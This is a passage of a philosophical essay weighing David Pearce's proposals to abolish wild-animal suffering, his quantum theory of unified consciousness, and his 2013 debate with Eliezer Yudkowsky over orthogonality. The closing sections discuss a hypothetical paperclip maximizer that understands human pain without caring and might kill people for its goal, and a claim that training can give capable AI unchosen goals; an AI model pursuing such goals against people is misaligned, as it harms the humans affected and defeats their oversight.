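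Critics object that ecosystems need predators. In the Dvorsky interview, Pearce accepted that predators are useful but asked whether "intelligent moral agents can perform that role better". They probably can when the task is controlling the number of elephants in a park. But predators may do more than keep numbers down. After wolves returned to Yellowstone in 1995, the elk herd shrank by 40 per cent in five years, and willows, aspens and beavers recovered along the streams. Some biologists doubt that the wolves caused so much of this change. Because experts still disagree about what one predator did in one park, they aren't ready to replace predators everywhere.

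Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for *Animal Liberation*, thought in 1973 that human interference would probably increase wild animals' suffering. He added that interfering would be right if people could be reasonably sure of greatly reducing that suffering. His objection rests on ignorance, so it gets weaker as ecologists learn more. It gives Pearce a reason to go slowly and do more research, but it doesn't show that the project is impossible.

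### Whether wildness matters

Some philosophers would object to redesigning wild nature even if it were ecologically feasible. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka compare wild animals to sovereign nations that are competent to run their own affairs. They support rescuing a drowning animal or stopping a disaster, but they think systematically ending predation would leave wild animals permanently dependent on humans, as if in a well-managed zoo. Elizabeth Cripps suggests that the risk of predation may be good for some animals. The American pronghorn evolved its speed partly to escape a now-extinct cheetah, and without such a fast predator it may never fully use its abilities.

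Pearce answers that only individual animals have interests, not species. If a lion that eats cultured meat is no longer a true lion, he says, then people who wear clothes and take medicine are no longer true humans. This is a good reply to anyone who cares about the purity of the species, but it is weaker against Donaldson and Kymlicka, who worry about the animals' own freedom. Pearce compares animals to small children, who need care more than independence, but this comparison fits a newborn zebra better than an adult wolf.

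The argument from competence has limits, as Donaldson and Kymlicka partly accept. Many fish and insects have enormous numbers of young, nearly all of which die soon after hatching, and it is hard to see what independence is worth to those young. So the case for leaving animals alone is strongest for large mammals, where Pearce's methods are most practical, and weakest for tiny animals, which he has the least idea how to help.

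Pearce suspects that much of the resistance to redesigning nature is status quo bias, a preference for whatever already exists. He asks whether anyone in a world without starvation, parasites or animals eaten alive would propose introducing them. Almost nobody would, and his question is a fair challenge to people who think predation is good in itself. But people in that world, like people in ours, would be right to distrust a plan to rebuild their ecosystems from scratch.

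Pearce also points out that humans already interfere with nature on a huge scale. Their purpose, however, is often the opposite of his. Conservationists in the United States, for example, teach captive-bred ferrets to hunt prairie dogs, and each ferret ideally kills four during a 30-day course before its release. People who accept this much management might accept more, but they would first have to change their minds about its purpose.

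### Who would agree to it

Pearce and his allies mostly agree that the main obstacle is political. Tomasik notes that governments have not even banned factory farming. People also hesitate to use gene drives against malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of children a year, so he can hardly imagine them accepting the risks for the sake of insects. Kevin Esvelt believes that editing wild genomes could spare billions of animals from suffering, but in *Gene drive should be a nonprofit technology* even he wants such tools used "wisely, if at all".

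Pearce told Tomasik in 2016 that he publishes blueprints anyway because sympathetic people "switch off" when helping small animals sounds hopeless. He thinks someone has to show that it is feasible before there can be a debate about whether it is right. Tomasik sees some merit in this, since people may be more willing to care about wild animals if they can imagine helping them without losing the rainforest. Magnus Vinding is less persuaded. He points out that ending factory farming is technically straightforward, yet most people still buy its products, which suggests that a lack of blueprints is not holding them back.

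Pearce's timescales have changed less than the technology has. In 2009 he thought the whole transition could take decades if governments agreed, though the sea might take centuries. In 2014, even with CRISPR available, he expected it to take centuries, for social reasons. He guessed that the world's last unpleasant experience would be a "micro-pain" in some obscure marine invertebrate. In *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, a 2021 forum discussion, he described self-contained happy ecosystems as "feasible even now". But in 2025 he conceded to Joy that such pilot projects were "still wholly theoretical", and he still predicted centuries more suffering. He no longer finds the biology unthinkable, as he did in 1995, but he cannot say when humanity would agree to use it.

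### Whether it should come first

In his elephant essay, Pearce anticipated part of the argument about priorities. Some people would rather spend the money on humans, and he replied that equally sentient beings deserve equal consideration, whatever their species. He found it "more compelling" to object that factory farms, his own most urgent priority, should come first.

Tomasik (2016), in *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative*, objects that wild animals may not be around long enough. He thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that machines will replace most biological life within a few centuries. If biological life does survive, either civilisation will have collapsed and nobody will be able to afford Pearce's project, or it will have advanced and the work will be much cheaper than it is now. This is a good argument against paying for large interventions today, but not against basic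 research, since later generations would need earlier work to build on.

Tomasik also worries about suffering in the machines themselves. Pearce doubts that digital computers can suffer, but Tomasik replies that even a small chance matters if there will be enough machine minds. If there were a 1 per cent chance that they could suffer, and 10,000 times as many of them as animal minds, they would account for a hundred times as much expected suffering. When Pearce linked to the essay on HedWeb, he asked whether his project rested on "a metaphysical mistake", presumably with this dispute in mind.

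The rest of Tomasik's case does not depend on sentient machines. He argues that if the capacity to suffer gives people any competitive edge, those who keep it will outcompete those who give it up, unless a worldwide authority stops them. The evolution of pain is weak evidence that it works better than gradients of bliss. Pearce observes that natural selection cannot reach a better design when the steps on the way are worse, which is why no animal moves on wheels. Nobody has tested the two systems against each other. Pearce told Joy that genetic safeguards could stop suffering from coming back, but someone would have to enforce them everywhere, which sounds much like the worldwide authority Tomasik describes.

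In the near term, Tomasik would rather reduce the number of wild animals than make them happier. He favours less spending on habitat conservation and more of the kinds of economic development that reduce insect numbers, because people already have selfish reasons to support both. He tentatively guesses that humans may already have reduced total suffering on Earth by about 10 per cent in this way. His plan is more practical than Pearce's, but it assumes that most wild lives are bad enough to be worth preventing, and many people would find it monstrous. Pearce prefers to keep the animals and improve their lives, but his negative utilitarianism gives him little reason to insist on this if destroying habitats would end more suffering sooner.

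Tomasik's own arithmetic is kinder to Pearce than his conclusions are. He imagines a $1 million campaign that adds one chance in 100,000 of halving the suffering of 1 per cent of wildlife for 50 years. Counting only insects, the expected benefit per dollar is

10<sup>18</sup> × 0.01 × 0.5 × 50 × 10<sup>−5</sup> ÷ 10<sup>6</sup> = 2.5 million insect-years of suffering.

His estimate for a campaign to eliminate the mosquitoes that bite humans is about 1.9 million. But he made up the one chance in 100,000 for illustration, and if the true chance were a thousand times smaller, the benefit would be too.

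Vinding has the strongest case against putting abolition first, because he accepts so much of Pearce's outlook. He agrees that reducing suffering is the overriding moral aim and that biotechnology should ideally abolish it. But in *Controlling for a thinker's big idea*, he says Pearce is overconfident that campaigning for abolition is the best use of extra effort. In *Priorities for reducing suffering*, he argues that the bottleneck is humanity's values, and that the worst possible futures matter most because they contain the most suffering. He compares focusing on those futures to a tax collector focusing on the rich.

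To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the world now contains one unit of suffering a year and there is a 1 per cent chance of a future containing a million units. Bringing abolition forward by a century would prevent 100 units, while cutting the chance of the terrible future to 0.9 per cent would prevent an expected 1,000.

Vinding reports that Pearce also accepts that avoiding worst-case outcomes is plausibly the main priority. Vinding's "critical question" is why anyone should then think that promoting abolition is among the best ways to avoid them. He considers the reply that eradicating smallpox was a good way to keep it from spreading into space. But unlike suffering, smallpox never had a useful function in animals, and governments were willing to pay to eradicate it.

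Pearce needs a better answer to this question than the smallpox comparison. But Vinding has not shown that his own alternatives, such as better values and institutions, would make the worst futures much less likely, and he grants that campaigning for abolition does more good than most things people could do. He and Tomasik both say that Pearce's work helped lead them to make suffering their priority. Two people are not much evidence, but their example suggests that Pearce's vision may do more good by changing people's values than by explaining how to genetically edit predators.

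## Whether a machine without feelings could be superintelligent, and what it would want

Tomasik worries about suffering in machines because he thinks Pearce might be wrong to rule it out. Pearce thinks separate bits cannot form a single experience, so he has to explain how separate neurons can.

### Minds made of superpositions

In quantum theory, a superposition is a single state that combines several possibilities, such as an atom being in two places. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, Pearce conjectures that a unified experience is a superposition of neurons. When someone sees a cat, the cells that handle its edges, colour and movement fire at about the same time. Pearce suggests that on a far shorter timescale these cells share one quantum state, and that this is why the person sees a cat rather than separate features. He told Vinding that this was a "crazy solution" but worth testing.

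The obvious obstacle is decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings makes superpositions unobservable in practice. The physicist Max Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how long a neuron could remain in a superposition of firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions enter a neuron when it fires, so each of them would have to be both inside and outside the cell. A single collision with another ion or a water molecule gives away where an ion is. If there are *N* ions and each collides Λ times a second, the superposition lasts about

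1 ÷ (*N* × Λ) = 1 ÷ (10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds.

Tegmark made a similar estimate for microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells that some other quantum theories of consciousness rely on.

| Event | Duration in seconds |
|---|---|
| Superposition of a neuron firing and not firing | 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−19</sup> |
| Superposition in a microtubule | 10<sup>−13</sup> |
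| A neuron firing | 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| Thought, speech or movement | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 1 |

Even the microtubule superposition lasts only about a billionth as long as the fastest neural firing. Tegmark added that a better-protected quantum process elsewhere in the brain would not help, because it would decohere as soon as it interacted with neurons.

Pearce accepts these figures but not Tegmark's conclusion that the brain is a classical system. He thinks experience is the intrinsic nature of the physical, so even a state that lasts 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds should feel like something. Our minds would then run at 10<sup>13</sup> to more than 10<sup>20</sup> frames a second, and we wouldn't notice the separate frames, just as we don't when watching a film.

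It is much less clear why the frames would show a cat instead of noise. In 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds, light travels about a thirtieth of the width of an atom, so no signal could pass between two neurons during a frame. Whatever arranges the picture must work over a vast number of frames, and ordinary neural activity already does that.

Pearce's answer is "quantum Darwinism", the physicist Wojciech Zurek's account of how some quantum states survive contact with their surroundings and leave copies. Pearce proposes that similar selection inside the brain favours superpositions that match the outside world. He admits he has not worked this out, and told Vinding he was not capable of writing the paper. The idea also seems to count against him, because he needs selection to preserve the kind of superposition that decoherence removes fastest. As Tegmark notes, decoherence normally favours states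 in which things have definite positions, which is why nobody sees a cat in two places at once.

### The proposed experiment

The conjecture can be tested in principle. An experimenter would grow a network of living neurons in a dish, train it to recognise several inputs, and record which cells fire together for each. They would then examine the network over less than a femtosecond (10<sup>−15</sup> seconds) using matter-wave interferometry, which reveals superpositions by their interference patterns. Pearce predicts interference involving exactly the cells that fire together. He says he is wrong if there is no interference, or if it involves irrelevant cells.

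Existing equipment cannot do this. Pearce cites experiments that found interference in molecules of 60 and 70 carbon atoms, but a neuron is far more complicated, and cooling it enough to slow decoherence would stop it working. In a 2016 comment, *David Pearce on the “Schrodinger’s Neurons Conjecture”*, he said he sometimes doubted anyone would ever do the experiment. In 2025 he was still asking what it would find.

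A positive result would astonish physicists, but it would not show that the superpositions felt like anything. Ma and Wang (2026) argue in *Quantum theories of consciousness* that any quantum theory must explain that further step. They review three theories that name a specific mechanism in the brain, which excludes more general proposals like Pearce's. The most developed of the three, by Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, concerns microtubules, and most of the evidence for it comes from material outside a living brain. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, is more favourable, partly because some anaesthetics seem to act on microtubules, and argues that a shared quantum state there would solve the binding problem. But support for Penrose and Hameroff's theory would count against Pearce's, because they think superpositions in the brain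 collapse on their own, and Pearce says his conjecture is false if they do.

### Binding without quantum states

Neuroscientists have explanations of binding that work on the timescale of ordinary brain signals. In *Neural limits of temporal feature binding in human visual cortex* (2026), Schönemann, Merkel and colleagues showed volunteers a colour in one place and an orientation in another, both of which kept changing, and asked which colour went with which orientation. They measured the magnetic fields from 45 volunteers' brains and found that correct answers depended on activity returning to the early visual cortex after about 120 milliseconds. When the display changed before this activity had finished, accuracy fell to chance.

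That helps explain how a brain matches features correctly. Pearce would reply that it does not explain why there is one subject who sees them together. *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* draws the same distinction.

Electromagnetic field theories try to explain why experience is unified. The brain's electrical activity produces a field, and *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the argument that this field can hold the parts of an experience together because it is a single entity. According to *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), such theories also predict that conventional digital computers are not conscious. Vinding asked Pearce why synchronised electromagnetic fields would not be enough. Pearce replied that the fields from an *incoherent* light source vary randomly, which did not answer the question. He later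 agreed that only quantum coherence seemed unified enough, but this is a judgement about what counts as one thing, and no experiment has settled it.

Pearce's quantum conjecture is therefore unlikely to be right, though his doubts about digital minds could be justified without it. His "exceedingly low" credence in such minds is harder to defend, because it requires confidence that no ordinary process can unify experience, and nobody has a well-tested account of what does unify it.

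### What a zombie cannot do

Pearce also argues that consciousness does computational work that no digital zombie can do. Some AI researchers think experience is as irrelevant to intelligence as the texture of the pieces is to a game of chess. Pearce told Joy that this must be wrong, since people can talk about their experiences, and that only minds can investigate what experiences are like.

People's talk about experience is good evidence that experience has effects in them, but it doesn't show that only experience could have those effects. A language model can write fluently about pain because it learned from people who have felt it. Pearce expects zombie AI to argue for abolitionism more convincingly than he can, though he thinks it has no experience to check its words against. That lack would handicap a machine studying a state of consciousness that nobody has described, but the machine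 could ask a volunteer to describe it. Pearce accepts that a digital computer could write the genomes of beings who would explore such states for it.

AI systems in 2026 solve famous open problems in mathematics and complete software tasks that would take a skilled person days. If Pearce is right that these systems have no unified minds, then much of intelligence does not require a unified mind.

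### Understanding pain without feeling it

In their 2013 online discussion, Pearce and Yudkowsky argued about what such a machine would want. Pearce started from the claim that it is irrational to put a weak preference above a strong one for no reason. He thought that if a stranger's wish to escape agony is far stronger than a rational agent's own wish for another paperclip, the agent should see that the stranger's wish matters more. Yudkowsky replied that this required "some stage at which a fact grabs control of a mind", however that mind was built, and he wanted Pearce to identify that stage.

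Pearce then imagined how someone might come to value paperclips above everything, perhaps through conditioning or electrodes in the brain's reward centres. Yudkowsky said that this was not the idea at all. A paperclip maximizer has a good model of what each action would lead to, and chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

E[number of paperclips | *a*],

the number of paperclips it expects if it does *a*. There is no pleasure or pain in this procedure, and no feeling about paperclips either. A superintelligence could surely work out which actions would produce the most paperclips, Yudkowsky argued, and an engineer could connect that calculation to a machine's movements.

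Pearce had in mind a machine that knew what experiences feel like. He asked how an unfeeling machine's goals could stay the same if it discovered consciousness. Anyone not profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it", he said, and a machine that discovered bliss might trade all its paperclips for more bliss. Another participant replied that, by the same logic, anyone who does not want to maximize paperclips has failed to understand their appeal.

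Yudkowsky argued that a paperclip maximizer could know exactly how much Pearce wanted happiness, and why he wrote papers about it, without being happy or sympathetic. Nothing Pearce did would surprise it. Pearce could say that it still lacked knowledge, because it had never felt what he felt. But Yudkowsky argued that if knowing a feeling means being moved by it, then Pearce cannot know what it is like to be a sentient paperclip maximizer, because that knowledge would move him to make paperclips too.

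Yudkowsky used "understand" to mean being able to predict something, while Pearce used it to mean knowing how something feels. Pearce's sense is reasonable, since someone who has never felt pain can learn everything in a medical textbook and still seem to be missing something. But a paperclip maximizer does not need that kind of understanding to make paperclips, and has no reason to seek it unless it would help.

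One participant compared the machine to a psychopath, who may be good at reading and exploiting other people's feelings. Pearce answered that psychopaths have a cognitive deficit. Everyone feels like the centre of the world, he said, but most people partly see through this illusion and psychopaths do not. This may be true of psychopaths, but a paperclip maximizer need not favour itself, and would melt itself down if that produced more paperclips.

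### Happiness seen from inside

Yudkowsky also tried to explain why Pearce found his own view so compelling. He argued that when happiness seems worth having for its own sake, a person is perceiving, from the inside, their brain's code for pursuing something, but cannot see that it is code. So when Pearce imagines another mind fully grasping happiness, he imagines it running the same code, and it seems to him that the other mind must care about happiness too. Yudkowsky said he had rejected Pearce's view in 2003, when he thought he understood where the feeling came from.

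Pearce objected that the brain can produce bliss and desire separately. He had heard that injecting heroin brings bliss without desire. He also said that blocking the dopamine system while stimulating certain opioid receptors can produce pleasure without motivation, and that doing roughly the reverse can produce desire without pleasure. If so, happiness cannot simply be an instruction to pursue something.

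Yudkowsky said he was reaching the limits of what he could answer confidently. He pointed out that heroin users want the drug again once it wears off, and suggested that a being with no desires or choices might not be capable of happiness.

Pearce's evidence counts against a simple version of Yudkowsky's explanation, but it counts more strongly against Pearce's own position. If someone can feel bliss without being motivated by it, it is hard to see why merely knowing about bliss should motivate every possible mind. Pearce could reply that bliss is valuable whether or not anyone wants it, but a machine might recognise that value and still not act on it.

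### Whether a model of pain would hurt

To predict how a person in agony would behave, a machine might run a model so detailed that it works just as that person's mind does. One participant in the discussion argued that the model would then be in agony too, so part of the paperclip maximizer would know what pain feels like.

One respondent pointed out that good predictions do not always need such detail. A Goodstein sequence, for example, is a series of whole numbers that may grow enormously but always ends at zero, so a program that prints 0 gives the same final answer as one that calculates every step. The respondent granted that some models would probably be conscious, since a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to avoid creating them.

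But a suffering model need not influence the machine that runs it. One participant compared the machine to a thrown rock with "suffering is wrong" painted on it, which does not swerve to avoid anyone's head. The model's pain would change the machine's behaviour only if it affected the part that made plans.

Pearce thinks none of this could happen in a digital computer, because the model would also lack consciousness. The question matters more for the full-spectrum superintelligence he imagines, which would feel other creatures' pain as its own. Such a mind would have a strong reason to stop its own pain, but it could do so by no longer paying attention to theirs, just as people who find slaughterhouse footage unbearable often turn it off and go on eating meat. Pearce's argument therefore requires a mind that keeps paying attention to suffering even though it hurts.

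### What Pearce concedes about orthogonality

In a second online discussion in 2013, Pearce distinguished biological minds, which feel pleasure and pain, from hypothetical paperclip maximizers. He thought intelligent biological minds would probably come to agree on phasing out suffering, unless the circle of beings people care about began to shrink. A participant replied that this seemed to assume the conclusion, and that agents who favoured themselves might gather more resources than impartial ones. Pearce admitted that taking others' perspectives does not guarantee acting on them, since people had become more considerate of animals while factory farming grew.

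He still struggled with the idea of a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. But if one was feasible, he said, "the Orthogonality thesis is most likely true".

Other critics reject the thesis without assuming that pain is objectively bad. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor argues that a mind's values and beliefs do not separate neatly, because a mind changes the concepts in which it expresses its goals as it becomes more intelligent. She may be right, but a machine could revise its idea of a paperclip many times without starting to care about anyone's pain. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the opposing view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that training can give a very capable AI strange goals that nobody chose, and that greater intelligence would not correct them.

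By 2025 Pearce was stating more firmly that agony is objectively bad. He told Joy that aliens might conceivably see our red as green, but they could not evolve to find agony pleasant and pleasure agonising. He recognised that this conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, but still allowed in the same answer that a zombie superintelligence could spread misery without knowing it.

Pearce and Yudkowsky disagree much less about how digital machines would behave than about how to describe that behaviour. If a machine killed people to turn them into paperclips, Pearce would say that it had failed to grasp the most important fact about them, and Yudkowsky would say that it knew and did not care. Since Pearce's theory of mind does not rule out such a disaster, he needs another reason to predict that it will not happen. He expects people with AI chips in their brains to keep up with zombie AI, but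 this is a forecast about engineering, and it depends on the chips arriving before the paperclip maximizer does.
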